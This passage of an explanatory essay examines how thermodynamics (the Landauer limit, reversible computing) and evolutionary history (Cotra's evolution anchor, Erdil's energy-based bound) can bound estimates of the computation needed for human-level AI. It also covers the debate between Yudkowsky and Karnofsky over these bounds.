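# Whether physics and evolutionary biology can bound estimates of future machine intelligence

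## What the bounds are meant to limit

Natural selection produced human intelligence, and no other process has yet produced anything like it from nothing. This took more than half a billion years from the first nervous systems, and sunlight falling on the whole planet fed the animals involved. Forecasters have asked whether this history helps them estimate when machines might match people. It could mean that engineers should expect to need a great deal of time and energy, or it could be encouraging, because natural selection succeeded without the foresight that engineers have. Other researchers start instead from the physics of brains and computer chips, asking how much energy a calculation uses, how fast signals travel and how quickly heat can escape.

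These calculations yield bounds, which are limits the true answer must fall within if the assumptions hold. People in the debate often fail to distinguish three kinds of bounds.

A requirement bound is a claim that building a given intelligence takes no more than a certain amount of computation, energy or time. In the same way, a family that moved house in four van trips has shown that four trips are enough, though someone who packs better might need only two.

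A capability ceiling is a claim that physics stops machine intelligence from passing some level, or from reaching that level on a given energy supply. Similarly, a litre of petrol holds enough energy to lift a one-tonne car about three and a half kilometres, and no improvement to the engine will lift the car higher on that litre.

A rate limit is a claim that intelligence cannot improve faster than some speed. Apple breeders face a similar limit because they have to wait several years for a seedling to bear fruit before choosing the parents of the next generation. More land lets them compare more seedlings, but it doesn't make the trees fruit sooner.

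A requirement bound can be true but very loose. The best-known example in this field is the evolution anchor, an estimate that nervous systems performed about 10^41 elementary calculations between the first neurons and humans. If that much computation would be enough to produce a human-level machine, the real requirement could be half as large or a trillion times smaller. The year in which somebody could afford that much computation is therefore, at best, a late date for the machine's arrival, and the bound gives no early date. Claiming that a human-level machine needs at least as much computation as evolution used requires a separate argument that no method needs less.

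A ceiling's usefulness depends on its distance from present technology. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 5 × 10^50 operations per second, with a memory that would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, sets this result aside as too high to be informative. Some ceilings are closer. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, notes that a molecular computer switching more than about 10^15 times per second would need more energy per switch than its chemical bonds can withstand. Ordinary processors run at a few billion cycles per second, so even this ceiling is several hundred thousand times higher than present speeds.

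### Units

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that the machine stores in a form of scientific notation. FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP/s measures the rate per second. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^17 is two orders of magnitude above 10^15.

A joule is a unit of energy, roughly what it takes to lift an apple one metre. A watt is one joule per second. According to *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, the Frontier supercomputer, the fastest in the world when the paper appeared, used 21 million watts to perform 1.685 × 10^18 FLOP/s. That is about 80 billion FLOP per joule.

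The same paper puts the human brain at about 12 watts. Most estimates that Carlsmith found lie between 10 and 20 watts, and he uses 20 as a high figure. That is little power for a machine, but the brain uses 20% of the body's energy while making up about 2% of its weight, as Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025) reports, and in infants the share of energy is closer to half.

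### The Landauer limit

Physics sets a minimum energy for one step in computing, the erasure of information. The physicist Rolf Landauer identified this limit in 1961, and deriving it requires only the statistical definition of entropy and the second law of thermodynamics.

Entropy, S, measures how many microscopic arrangements a system could be in, given what an observer knows about it. Boltzmann's formula is S = k ln W, where W is the number of arrangements and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. A memory cell that holds 0 or 1 with equal probability has twice as many possible arrangements as one that certainly holds 0. Resetting the cell to 0 therefore halves W and lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2. Under the second law, total entropy cannot fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k ln 2. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T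 raises their entropy by Q/T, so Q must be at least kT ln 2. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this minimum is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or 2.87 × 10^-21 joules per bit.

*Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (Frank, 2019) treats the principle as a rigorous consequence of century-old physics and cites several laboratory experiments that confirm it. It adds that an isolated random bit is already entropy, so moving it from the machine into the surroundings need not increase the total. Total entropy permanently increases when the machine discards a bit that was correlated with other bits, as any computed result is with its inputs, because the surroundings scramble the correlation beyond recovery.

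Present machines use far more energy than this minimum. According to Scientific American's *‘Momentum Computing’ Pushes Technology’s Thermodynamic Limits*, silicon chips release heat equal to a few thousand times the Landauer limit for each logical operation, and it would be hard to get future silicon below about a hundred times the limit. A FLOP uses much more energy than a logical operation, since it takes thousands of transistors to multiply two numbers. At Frontier's efficiency, each FLOP uses about four billion times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit.

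Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, estimate that neurons also fall far short of the physical optimum, using 10^8 times as much energy per bit of computation. In an interview, Frankel's *The Thermodynamic Limits of Intelligence* (2022), the physicist David Wolpert argued from gaps like this that other constraints must hold back both brains and chips, such as having to build with noisy neurons or standard silicon circuits. His reasoning was that evolution strongly favored brains that use less energy, and chip designers have strong reasons to save power, yet neither brains nor chips have come near the limit.

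### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, which a computer can in principle avoid. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs, and the gate keeps no record of which. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses no information because its input can always be recovered from its output. In reversible computing, every step has this property. An adder, for example, becomes reversible if it keeps one of the two numbers alongside the sum.

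A computer that kept all its intermediate results would soon fill its memory. *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* describes the solution Charles Bennett found in 1973. The machine performs the whole computation, prints the answer, then runs backwards to its starting state. The backward run clears the intermediate results without erasing them in Landauer's sense.

Making a computation reversible takes extra memory or time. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) cites results in which, for particular models of computation, memory grows with the square of the original need or running time grows exponentially. But Carlsmith, relying on conversations with physicists, expects something like a small multiplicative factor in time and circuit size.

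Hardware is the greater difficulty. A reversible program saves no energy on a chip that wastes it in other ways, and the usual way to avoid that waste, changing voltages gradually, makes the chip slow. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* describes Ice River, a test chip that combines reversible logic with gradual voltage changes and recovers part of its own energy. It used around 30% less energy than a regular chip on the same computation. Vaire Computing, where Frank now works, built the chip. Engineers outside the company told Science News that the test was promising but that wide use is a long way off. Some losses would remain in any case. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) points out that conventional chips lose 30 to 60% of their energy in wires and signal repeaters, and Sandberg notes that even a reversible computer must use energy to correct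 errors.

Whether the Landauer limit caps machine capability depends on how well reversible computing can be made to work. Frank writes of "potentially unlimited long-term improvements in computational efficiency". *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* accepts that reversible computing works in principle but considers it unlikely at the speeds ordinary processors need, let alone those a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds human intelligence) would need.

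### How much computation matches a brain

The other recurring number in this debate is the brain estimate, the computing speed in FLOP/s judged enough to match what a human brain does. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith compiled the most detailed version for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He consulted more than thirty experts and used four methods.

The mechanistic method estimates the computation needed to model the brain's signalling in enough detail to reproduce its performance. The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions across which neurons pass signals. Each receives 0.1 to 1 signals per second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. Carlsmith allows one FLOP per signal at the low end and 100 at the high end, which leaves room for learning and some complications of synaptic chemistry. The resulting estimate is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

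The estimate depends heavily on the decision to count events. A model that updated every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a signal arrived, would need at least 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. One recent neural-network model of a single, highly detailed neuron needs about 10^10 FLOP/s, so modeling 10^11 neurons this way would take about 10^21 FLOP/s.

The functional method takes the computation used by an artificial system that does part of the brain's work and scales it up to the whole brain. An image classifier with roughly human accuracy on a standard test needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to label ten pictures a second. If this covers 1% of what the visual cortex does, and fully human performance would take a hundred times more computation, the estimate for the whole brain is 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Carlsmith says he made up these inputs. Similar estimates from models of the retina reach 10^20 FLOP/s.

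Carlsmith's limit method uses Landauer's principle. At body temperature, 20 watts allow at most 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second. An ordinary operation on 8-bit numbers erases at least 8 bits, so a computer running on the brain's power could perform no more than about 10^21 of them per second. This may not limit how many operations a computer would need to match the brain, because the brain may not work by such operations. Carlsmith compares it to an old bridge whose builders used no more than 100,000 pounds of mortar. If the bridge is brick and each brick takes a pound of mortar, 100,000 bricks are enough for a new one. If the bridge is steel, the amount of mortar can't be used to work out how many bricks a new one would need. Several physicists he spoke to expected the bound to hold anyway, because useful operations in the brain probably dissipate far more energy than the minimum. He discusses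 his remaining method, which uses the brain's internal communication bandwidth, only briefly and did not vet it.

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. These are personal degrees of confidence, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk may have leaned towards low numbers. He also observes that it is easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is necessary, which is why the brain estimate belongs with the requirement bounds. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* raises a more basic reservation, that any conversion of nervous activity into FLOP/s is difficult at best and possibly a mismeasurement.

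If a 20-watt brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP/s, it gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, about 600 times what the Frontier supercomputer achieves. Across Carlsmith's mechanistic range, the brain's advantage runs from a factor of 6 to 60,000.

The estimate covers the computation needed to run a mind that already exists, not to create one. In machine learning, creating a system usually takes far more computation than running it. An image classifier that Carlsmith cites uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train. By 2020 a supercomputer was running at 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, well above his central figure, but nobody had the software to make it think like a person. Evolution is relevant because it is the only known example of how such software came into being.

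### Selection as a search

Natural selection can be described as a search through possible organisms. Mutation and the reshuffling of genes make offspring differ from their parents. Variants that leave more descendants pass on more of their genes to the next generation, whether or not those genes will be useful later.

Evolution runs many trials at once, because every living animal is a separate trial. But the steps across generations must happen one after another, because no animal can inherit an improvement that its ancestors have not yet acquired. The serial depth of a process is the number of steps that must happen in sequence. A species that breeds every twenty years passes through 50,000 generations in a million years, whether it has ten thousand members or ten billion.

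A total count of computation does not show this difference. A thousand animals over a million generations and a million animals over a thousand generations make the same number of trials, but only the longer sequence has room for a million successive changes. Serial depth therefore matters most for rate limits, which depend as much on the time each step takes as on the number of steps. In biology, each step takes one generation. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, identifies the time needed to simulate each candidate as the limit on speed for a machine that improves itself by an evolutionary method. Physical experiments add further delays when an improvement involves new hardware.

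A computer's steps can be far shorter than a biological generation, but their length has a lower limit because no signal can travel faster than light. Light takes a nanosecond to travel thirty centimetres, and Sandberg infers that faster machines must also be more compact if their parts are to work together without long delays. Training a neural network, like natural selection, combines parallel and sequential work. Thousands of chips process examples at the same time, but each update starts from the values produced by the previous one.

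## Counting the computation done by nervous systems in evolutionary history

Natural selection ran its search on living animals, so one way to estimate the cost of the search is to add up what their nervous systems did. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made this sum for Open Philanthropy, the organisation for which Carlsmith estimated the computing power of the brain. TAI stands for transformative AI, which Ajeya Cotra defines as software that affects the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She wanted to know when somebody could afford to train such software, and the evolution anchor was one of six starting points for her answer. The sum itself is short:

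10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP

### The three factors

Because nearly all animals have neurons, Cotra dates the first nervous systems to when animals split off from other complex life, about 600 million years ago, or 1.9 × 10^16 seconds. She later writes of about a billion years. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023), a review of criticisms of the anchor, equates a billion years with 10^16 seconds, but a billion years is 3.2 × 10^16 seconds, and 10^16 seconds is only 317 million years. The error hardly matters in an estimate this rough. If the other factors stay the same, the total is 1.9 × 10^41 FLOP for 600 million years and 3.2 × 10^41 FLOP for a billion.

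Cotra took the number of animals from a blog post that estimates how many of each kind are alive today. It puts the population of nematodes, which are small worms, between 10^20 and 10^22, and she used the middle of that range, 10^21. The best-known nematode, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses, and she assumed that each worm performs 10^4 FLOP/s. This gives a total of 10^25 FLOP/s for all nematodes.

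Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the nematodes. There were far fewer people for almost all of human history, while the smallest animals were probably about as common in the past as they are now, so Cotra treated the average animal over the whole period as a nematode. Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, a long essay on her report and the dispute over it, gives the factors as 10^20 animals and 10^5 FLOP/s each, which multiply to the same total of 10^25 FLOP/s.

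A tenfold error in any one factor changes the total to 10^40 or 10^42. If all three factors were off by ten in the same direction, the total would be 10^38 or 10^44, and errors in opposite directions would partly cancel. The length of time can't be off by a factor of ten. Ten times more would be over three billion years, much longer than animals have existed, and ten times less would start the count after the dinosaurs died. The other two factors could easily be off by that much. The range for nematodes alone already allows for a factor of ten either way. If a worm's 7,500 synapses work like the human synapses in Carlsmith's estimate, they need between 750 and 750,000 FLOP/s.

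Cotra notes that her sum leaves out the forerunners of true neurons and the DNA of early animals, which might take more computation to simulate than their few nerve cells. It also leaves out the animals' environment, which several critics consider a serious omission. However, Ahuja and Schmidt worked from the sunlight reaching the Earth instead of a count of animals and arrived at about 2 × 10^40 FLOP, not far below her figure.

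### Why it is a soft upper bound

Estimating what engineers will need from the computation evolution used requires assuming that people can search for an intelligent design at least as efficiently as natural selection did. If they can, an amount of computation that was enough for evolution should also be enough for them. Ahuja and Schmidt call the result a soft upper bound, and Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, calls it "a particularly conservative soft upper bound" in *Replies to Ancient Tweets*. The bound is soft because the assumption is likely but not certain.

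Cotra gave a 10% chance that training a transformative system with the methods of 2020 would take more computation than the evolution anchor. She considered 25% defensible but could not see how anyone would defend 50%. Her main reason was that machine learning had already matched some evolved abilities, such as recognising objects, with vastly less computation than evolution used to produce them. AlphaStar, for example, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Evolution used that much in less than a second. If learning always took as much computation as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably something like tiny jellyfish.

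She also thought engineers could avoid some of evolution's waste. The number of animals alive at any time depends on how many the environment can support, not on how many an efficient search would need. Survival is also a noisy test of ability, as a later section on the slowness of blind selection explains. Alexander similarly doubts that producing human intelligence required evolving all of Australia's marsupials.

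These reasons point to a figure below 10^41, and Cotra considered using a lower one. She kept 10^41 partly to make up for what the sum leaves out, and partly because she expected some researchers to argue that even evolution's total would not be enough. Instead, she gave the estimate a long tail towards smaller amounts. She says she spent less time on this anchor than on any other.

### The other starting points and the 10% weight

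Cotra's remaining estimates start from brains, genomes and neural networks. A neural network's parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, and bigger networks need more training examples. The computation needed for each example depends on how long the system must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. Someone can judge a single word in a sentence at once, but a business plan may take years to judge. Her estimates for a roughly brain-sized network differ by seven orders of magnitude depending on this delay.

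| Starting point | Median FLOP to train a transformative system with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime of brain activity | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
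| All nervous systems in evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | no estimate | 10% |

The lifetime figure shows how much judgement went into the table. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this a thousandfold because artificial systems need far more experience than children do. She then raised the median another tenfold, reasoning that companies would already have built transformative AI if the cheapest runs were enough.

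The weights are her probabilities that each row describes the least computation that would be enough. She thought it 90% likely that the evolution anchor's computation or less would be enough, and 80% likely that the long-feedback network's or less would be. The evolution anchor gets the 10% in between, which is her probability that the true requirement was in that region, not that evolution's total would be enough. She warned in the announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that the particular numbers were still very much in flux.

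### From computation to dates

According to Alexander, a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020. At that price the evolution anchor would have cost 10^24 dollars, around ten billion years of the world's economic output. But Cotra expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years, and better software to halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. If both trends hold, the cost of reaching a fixed goal falls tenfold in about four years, or in about eight if only the hardware keeps improving. A tenfold error in the evolution anchor therefore moves its projected date by only four to eight years, so a rough estimate can still give a usable date.

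According to Alexander's summary, the report combined all six starting points, allowed for growth in company spending, and gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. A table in *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* rounds the report's central date to 2050 and lists 2040 for its aggressive assumptions and 2090 for its conservative ones.

The evolution anchor had little influence on that central date. Alexander doubled its weight to 20%. He also lowered economic growth and the share of national income that anyone would spend on training, slowed the gains from hardware, and sped up those from software. Together, these changes moved the median only to about 2065. The anchor mattered more for the far end of the forecast. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, notes that on Cotra's projections somebody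 could afford to perform as many computations as all animals in history by 2100.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks such numbers are useless for forecasting. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argues this through imaginary conversations with earlier forecasters. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans across cognitive tasks.

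Yudkowsky begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used the retina to estimate that the brain performs about 10^13 operations per second. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and human-level AI to arrive at around the same time. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Moravec could plot only the supply of computing power, and Yudkowsky argues that the date also depends on how much people know about building minds and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge.

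Yudkowsky thinks that counting evolution's computation to forecast AI repeats Moravec's mistake, even though the count covers creating a mind as well as running one. He argues that researchers who invent an AI program and then train it will use computation so differently from natural selection that neither total can be used to estimate the other. He recalls a forecaster from around 2006 who made such a count and arrived at about 10^43 operations, though Yudkowsky is unsure of the exact figure.

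Yudkowsky's parody makes the same inference with energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so by analogy AGI should also need about 20 watts and should arrive when technology can supply a computer with that much power. Nobody believes this, because people know that neurons use energy to pump ions across membranes while chips use it to switch transistors, and that the two processes have little in common. People know much less about how brains use computation, or how a future AI will. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who did know would find just as large a difference, and that comparing brains and AI by computation looks reasonable only because people lack this knowledge.

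Yudkowsky also argues that a sufficiently skilled designer could match a human mind with fewer operations per second than the brain uses. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so anything a person recognises in an instant must take the brain no more than about a hundred steps in a row. The brain makes up for its slowness by doing an enormous number of things at once. A fast chip can imitate this by working through the parallel tasks one after another, but many slow processors cannot in general match a fast one on tasks whose steps must be done in order. Yudkowsky is therefore not claiming that 10^41 is too low, and he expects AI earlier than Cotra does. Alexander reports that Yudkowsky once offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

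### Karnofsky's reply

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky answers that Yudkowsky mostly attacked a claim Cotra did not make, that engineers would build AI by the expensive methods whose cost she estimated. He says she reasoned that once somebody can afford an expensive method that would work, somebody will plausibly have built the system by that method or a cheaper one. A new approach to AI would then make it arrive earlier, which is consistent with an upper bound on the arrival date.

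Elsewhere Karnofsky contrasts Cotra's report with climate models, which try to include every major influence on temperature and predict the result, whereas the report leaves out things that will certainly matter, such as whether researchers find a much better algorithm or struggle to create tasks on which a system could practise. He therefore uses the report to decide which forecasts would surprise him. In 2021 he gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100.

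He also responds to the parody directly in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He says he would be interested in a forecast based on energy if AI got steadily better as machines put more power to useful work, if machines showed insect-like abilities at about the power an insect uses and were only now approaching the power of a human brain, and if no better measure were available. He thinks computation comes much closer than energy to meeting these conditions. He also sees more reason to expect scientists to use computation about as well as the brain does than to expect them to use power that well.

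The brain is far more energy-efficient than the Frontier supercomputer, which supports this distinction. Engineers can't build a brain out of neurons, so 20 watts is not a bound on the power that present machines require. The parody shows that a biological total is a bound for engineers only if they use the resource at least as well as biology did. They clearly don't with energy. They have a good chance of doing better with computation, because there the comparison is with natural selection, which had no foresight and used most of its total on worms.

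Yudkowsky's argument is stronger against a central estimate. If evolution's methods and human methods have little in common, there is no reason to expect the computation actually required to be near 10^41 rather than a trillion times lower. Karnofsky says it is fair to reject such a number as a median, but he does not accept that the number is irrelevant.

Yudkowsky did address the idea of a soft upper bound, in a passage that Karnofsky's reply quotes. He answered that the method whose computation was being estimated might not work at all. He suspected that a network with the same design as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level however large it became, perhaps at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Later models have gone well beyond GPT-4, but their developers changed the training methods as well as the scale, so this isn't a clean test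 of his claim. In any case, the passage concerns the neural-network rows of Cotra's table, whereas evolution did produce intelligence at least once.

In a review that Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, Jennifer Lin points out that rerunning evolution on a computer would require a range of possible designs as rich as the one evolution explored. A search using 10^41 FLOP would fail if that range did not include an intelligent design. The bound therefore depends on knowing how to set up the search as well as on having enough computation to run it.

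Even a sound upper bound might be too high to be useful. In the discussion under Karnofsky's reply, one reader argued that simulating evolution in enough detail would surely be sufficient, but would take so much computation that it had no bearing on when AI will arrive. A response noted that Cotra's projections gave about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century even on the evolution anchor alone. That date is late, but it still counts against the view that AI is centuries away.

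### Does the anchor have to explain deep learning?

Jacob Cannell, who has written about the energy efficiency of brains and chips, criticizes the anchor for failing to explain past progress in AI. He thinks forecasters should look for simple models that account for that progress, then use the best of them to predict what comes next. He argues that a theory tying intelligence to the total computation of evolution does not predict that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, would succeed when it did. He considers the theory too improbable to deserve any weight and thinks it undermines the whole report. He proposes instead that AI gains an ability about when researchers can afford to train a network comparable to the smallest piece of brain that does the same job.

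Ege Erdil, who has calculated his own upper bound from the Earth's energy supply, replied that Cannell had misread evolution's total, which is an amount that should be enough for AGI and was not the report's central estimate. Over ten years, deep learning researchers had increased the computation in their training runs by six or seven orders of magnitude, and Erdil did not see how the resulting progress could be strong evidence against a requirement of around 10^40 FLOP for AGI.

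Erdil is right about the upper bound. It leaves open whether less computation would be enough, so deep learning's success is not evidence against it. But Cotra also gave a 10% chance that the true requirement was about as large as the bound, and Cannell's objection does apply to that estimate. Cotra had made much the same argument herself, using AlphaStar as an example, and it was part of her reason for expecting something that needs less computation to work.

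### What present training runs show

AlphaStar was the largest training run of 2019, at about 10^23 FLOP. By September 2025, the largest published estimate for a single run was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 5,000 times more. At 10^25 FLOP per second, nervous systems performed that much computation every 50 seconds. The evolution anchor is about 200 trillion times larger than the 2025 estimate.

Better software narrows this gap slightly. Forecasters account for it with effective compute, a measure that treats a doubling of software efficiency as a doubling of computation. At the rate Cotra assumed, five years of improvement would make each FLOP three to six times as effective as it was in 2020, which closes less than one of the fourteen orders of magnitude.

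The amount of computation used in training is close to what Cotra expected. Alexander reports that she projected a billion-dollar training run by 2025. A billion dollars would buy 4 × 10^26 FLOP that year, if a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and prices halved every two and a half years. Moravec was also nearly right about the supply of computing power, but his forecast failed for other reasons.

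By 2026, the strongest AI systems could write working software and solve research-level problems in mathematics. No animal that evolved in the first minute after nervous systems appeared could do anything similar. If learning an ability took as much computation as evolving it, these systems would be impossible. This is a stronger version of Cotra's point about AlphaStar, and it weighs heavily against treating 10^41 FLOP as the likely requirement. The comparison favors the machines, because they learn from text written by people, whom evolution had to produce first. This hardly matters for a forecast, since engineers already have the text.

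None of this shows that 10^41 FLOP is wrong as an upper bound, since a bound can be loose and still correct. To refute it, somebody would have to use about 10^41 FLOP competently and still fail to build AI that transforms the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and nobody can come close to using that much computation. Today's models don't confirm the bound either, because they have not yet had that effect.

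The evidence is more informative about the lowest estimates in Cotra's table. The largest training run used 500 times the raw total for a human lifetime, 10^24 FLOP. Even after the adjustment for better software, that is several times less than the 10^28 FLOP she settled on for the lifetime estimate, and thousands of times less than her lowest estimate for a brain-sized network. Most of the amounts she considered plausible are still untested.

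The upper bound has a limited effect on a forecast of what happens next. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the requirement lies between 5 × 10^26 and 10^41 FLOP, and considers every order of magnitude in between equally likely. Each then gets a probability of about 7%. With an upper bound of 10^60 instead, each would get about 3%. Raising the bound by nineteen orders of magnitude therefore only roughly halves the chance that the next tenfold increase will be enough. Real forecasters know more than this, and what they learn from the latest models can easily outweigh the difference. In 2023, Ahuja and Schmidt already considered Cotra's report less informative than it had been two years earlier, because people could extrapolate from the growing abilities of actual systems.

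In 2022, Cotra also moved her own median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She kept the general approach. In *AI Timelines*, a later written dialogue, she and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed about the forecast but still worked from the amount of computation that transformative AI would need.

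## Converting the Earth's energy supply into computation

Cotra's total of 10^41 FLOP depends on how many worms are alive and how much computation each one performs, and nobody knows either number well. Ege Erdil, who defended the evolution anchor against Cannell, bounded evolution's computation without counting animals by treating the Earth as a single computer that runs on sunlight. Living things can't have used more energy than the planet received, and the Landauer limit gives the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Dividing the energy received by this minimum gives the largest number of bits that anything on Earth could have erased.

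### Erdil's calculation

Ahuja and Schmidt set out Erdil's steps in their review of the evolution anchor. The Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, roughly the sunlight it absorbs. The planet radiates nearly all of this back into space as heat, but the full amount still counts because a computer also turns the energy it uses into heat. Erdil began with a temperature of 3 kelvin, close to that of empty space, at which the Landauer limit is about 3 × 10^-23 joules per bit. Dividing the energy budget by this limit gives about 10^47 bit erasures a year.

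He then reduced this number for four reasons:

| Reason for the cut | Divide by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin | 100 | Physics |
| Each FLOP takes many bit erasures | 100 to 1,000 | A convention, when applied to animals |
| Real systems use more energy than the Landauer limit | 10,000 to 100,000 | A guess that measurements can check |
| Most of the energy had no part in evolution | 100 to 1,000 | A guess |

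Together, the cuts reduce the estimate by a factor of between 10^10 and 10^13. Erdil's result corresponds to a factor of about 10^11, which leaves 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. Over the same period, the smallest cuts would give 10^46 FLOP and the largest 10^43, so his figure is towards the high end of his range, as an upper bound should be.

Erdil's bound is ten thousand times Cotra's figure. Under her assumptions, the cost of reaching a fixed goal falls tenfold every four to eight years, so using Erdil's bound instead of hers would delay the date when somebody could afford the computation by 16 to 32 years.

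### Physics and guesswork in the cuts

Only the temperature correction is pure physics. The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, and an animal on a planet at 300 kelvin can't release its heat at 3 kelvin. With this correction, a billion years of sunlight can erase about 10^54 bits. The remaining nine orders of magnitude, from 10^54 erasures down to 10^45 FLOP, come from Erdil's judgement. Even the physical part limits only what happened on Earth, since a computer may need more energy to simulate a process than the process used.

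The number of bits a chip erases per FLOP depends on its circuit design. *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* (2025), a paper on neural networks, gives a simplest estimate of the minimum energy for a FLOP on 32-bit numbers of roughly 10^-19 joules. That is enough to erase about 35 bits at room temperature, or roughly one for each bit of the answer. Erdil's range is higher, which is reasonable for ordinary hardware because a multiplying circuit discards many intermediate results. An engineer could determine the number for a given chip by counting the bits it discards. Neurons don't multiply 32-bit numbers, so anyone estimating evolution's computation in FLOPs has no equivalent count and must choose how many erasures to treat as one FLOP.

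*The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells* (Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues, 2017) gives better evidence on how far living things are from the Landauer limit. It compares the energy cells use to copy information with the least that any physical process would need. A ribosome, the structure in a cell that builds proteins, adds one of twenty kinds of amino acid at each step. Going from twenty equally likely possibilities to one lowers the entropy by k ln 20, so each step needs at least kT ln 20, or 1.24 × 10^-20 joules. The ribosome uses four molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, per step. These supply 3.17 × 10^-19 joules, about 26 times the minimum. Copying DNA, which has four possible letters at each position, takes 165 times its minimum.

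These ratios leave out some of the entropy change, such as that from gathering loose molecules into a chain, so cells are probably slightly closer to the true minimum. They also cover only the copying step. The smallest bacteria use over ten times more energy per useful amino acid than the largest, because they use so much energy to replace damaged proteins. Large bacteria, yeast and mammalian cells all come close to the ribosome's own efficiency.

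Synapses are much less efficient, with Kempes and colleagues citing estimates of 10^5 to 10^8 times the limit. Levy and Calvert's figure for neurons is at the top of that range. Erdil's factor of 10^4 to 10^5 therefore lies between the figures for molecules and synapses. He probably lowered his bound too little if only nervous systems count, leaving it looser than necessary, but he may have lowered it too much if the molecular work of cells counts as well.

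Figures from the same paper allow a rough check of Erdil's total of 10^45 FLOP. The paper estimates that the whole biosphere adds 1.86 × 10^30 amino acids and copies 2.54 × 10^29 DNA letters per second. An amino acid carries 4.3 bits and a DNA letter carries 2, so over a billion years this comes to nearly 3 × 10^47 bits. At Erdil's rate of 100 to 1,000 bits per FLOP, this equals 3 × 10^44 to 3 × 10^45 FLOP, so his total is about large enough to include this molecular copying. The check is weak because the biosphere figures vary by orders of magnitude with the assumed size and growth rate of bacteria, but it fits Ahuja and Schmidt's view that the bound comfortably covers all nerve activity.

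Such figures also explain a claim by the Santa Fe Institute that the biosphere computes orders of magnitude more efficiently than supercomputers, even counting all the sunlight that falls on the Earth as its energy input. Most of the computation in this comparison is copying, which ribosomes and DNA do with very little energy, so a forecaster can't infer from it that thinking takes equally little.

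Erdil's last reduction, for the share of energy that went into evolution, has the least support. Plants and algae store very roughly a thousandth of the sunlight's energy as food, which is at the low end of his range. Microbes and the plants themselves use most of that food, and animals use most of their portion for muscles, guts and growth, so nervous systems must have received much less than a thousandth of the sunlight's energy.

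### The least energy that natural selection needs

A different calculation starts from what selection does to a population. Wolpert (2018), in *The free energy requirements of biological organisms; implications for evolution*, extended Landauer's reasoning from erasing a bit to any process that turns inputs into outputs. He derived the least free energy, meaning energy available to do work, that such a process can use:

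least free energy = kT × (entropy of inputs − entropy of outputs) + labour

Labour here means physical work such as making chemical bonds or moving a limb. Wolpert notes that the input could be one generation of a population and its environment, and the output could be the next generation after selection. The formula then gives the minimum free energy needed to run natural selection.

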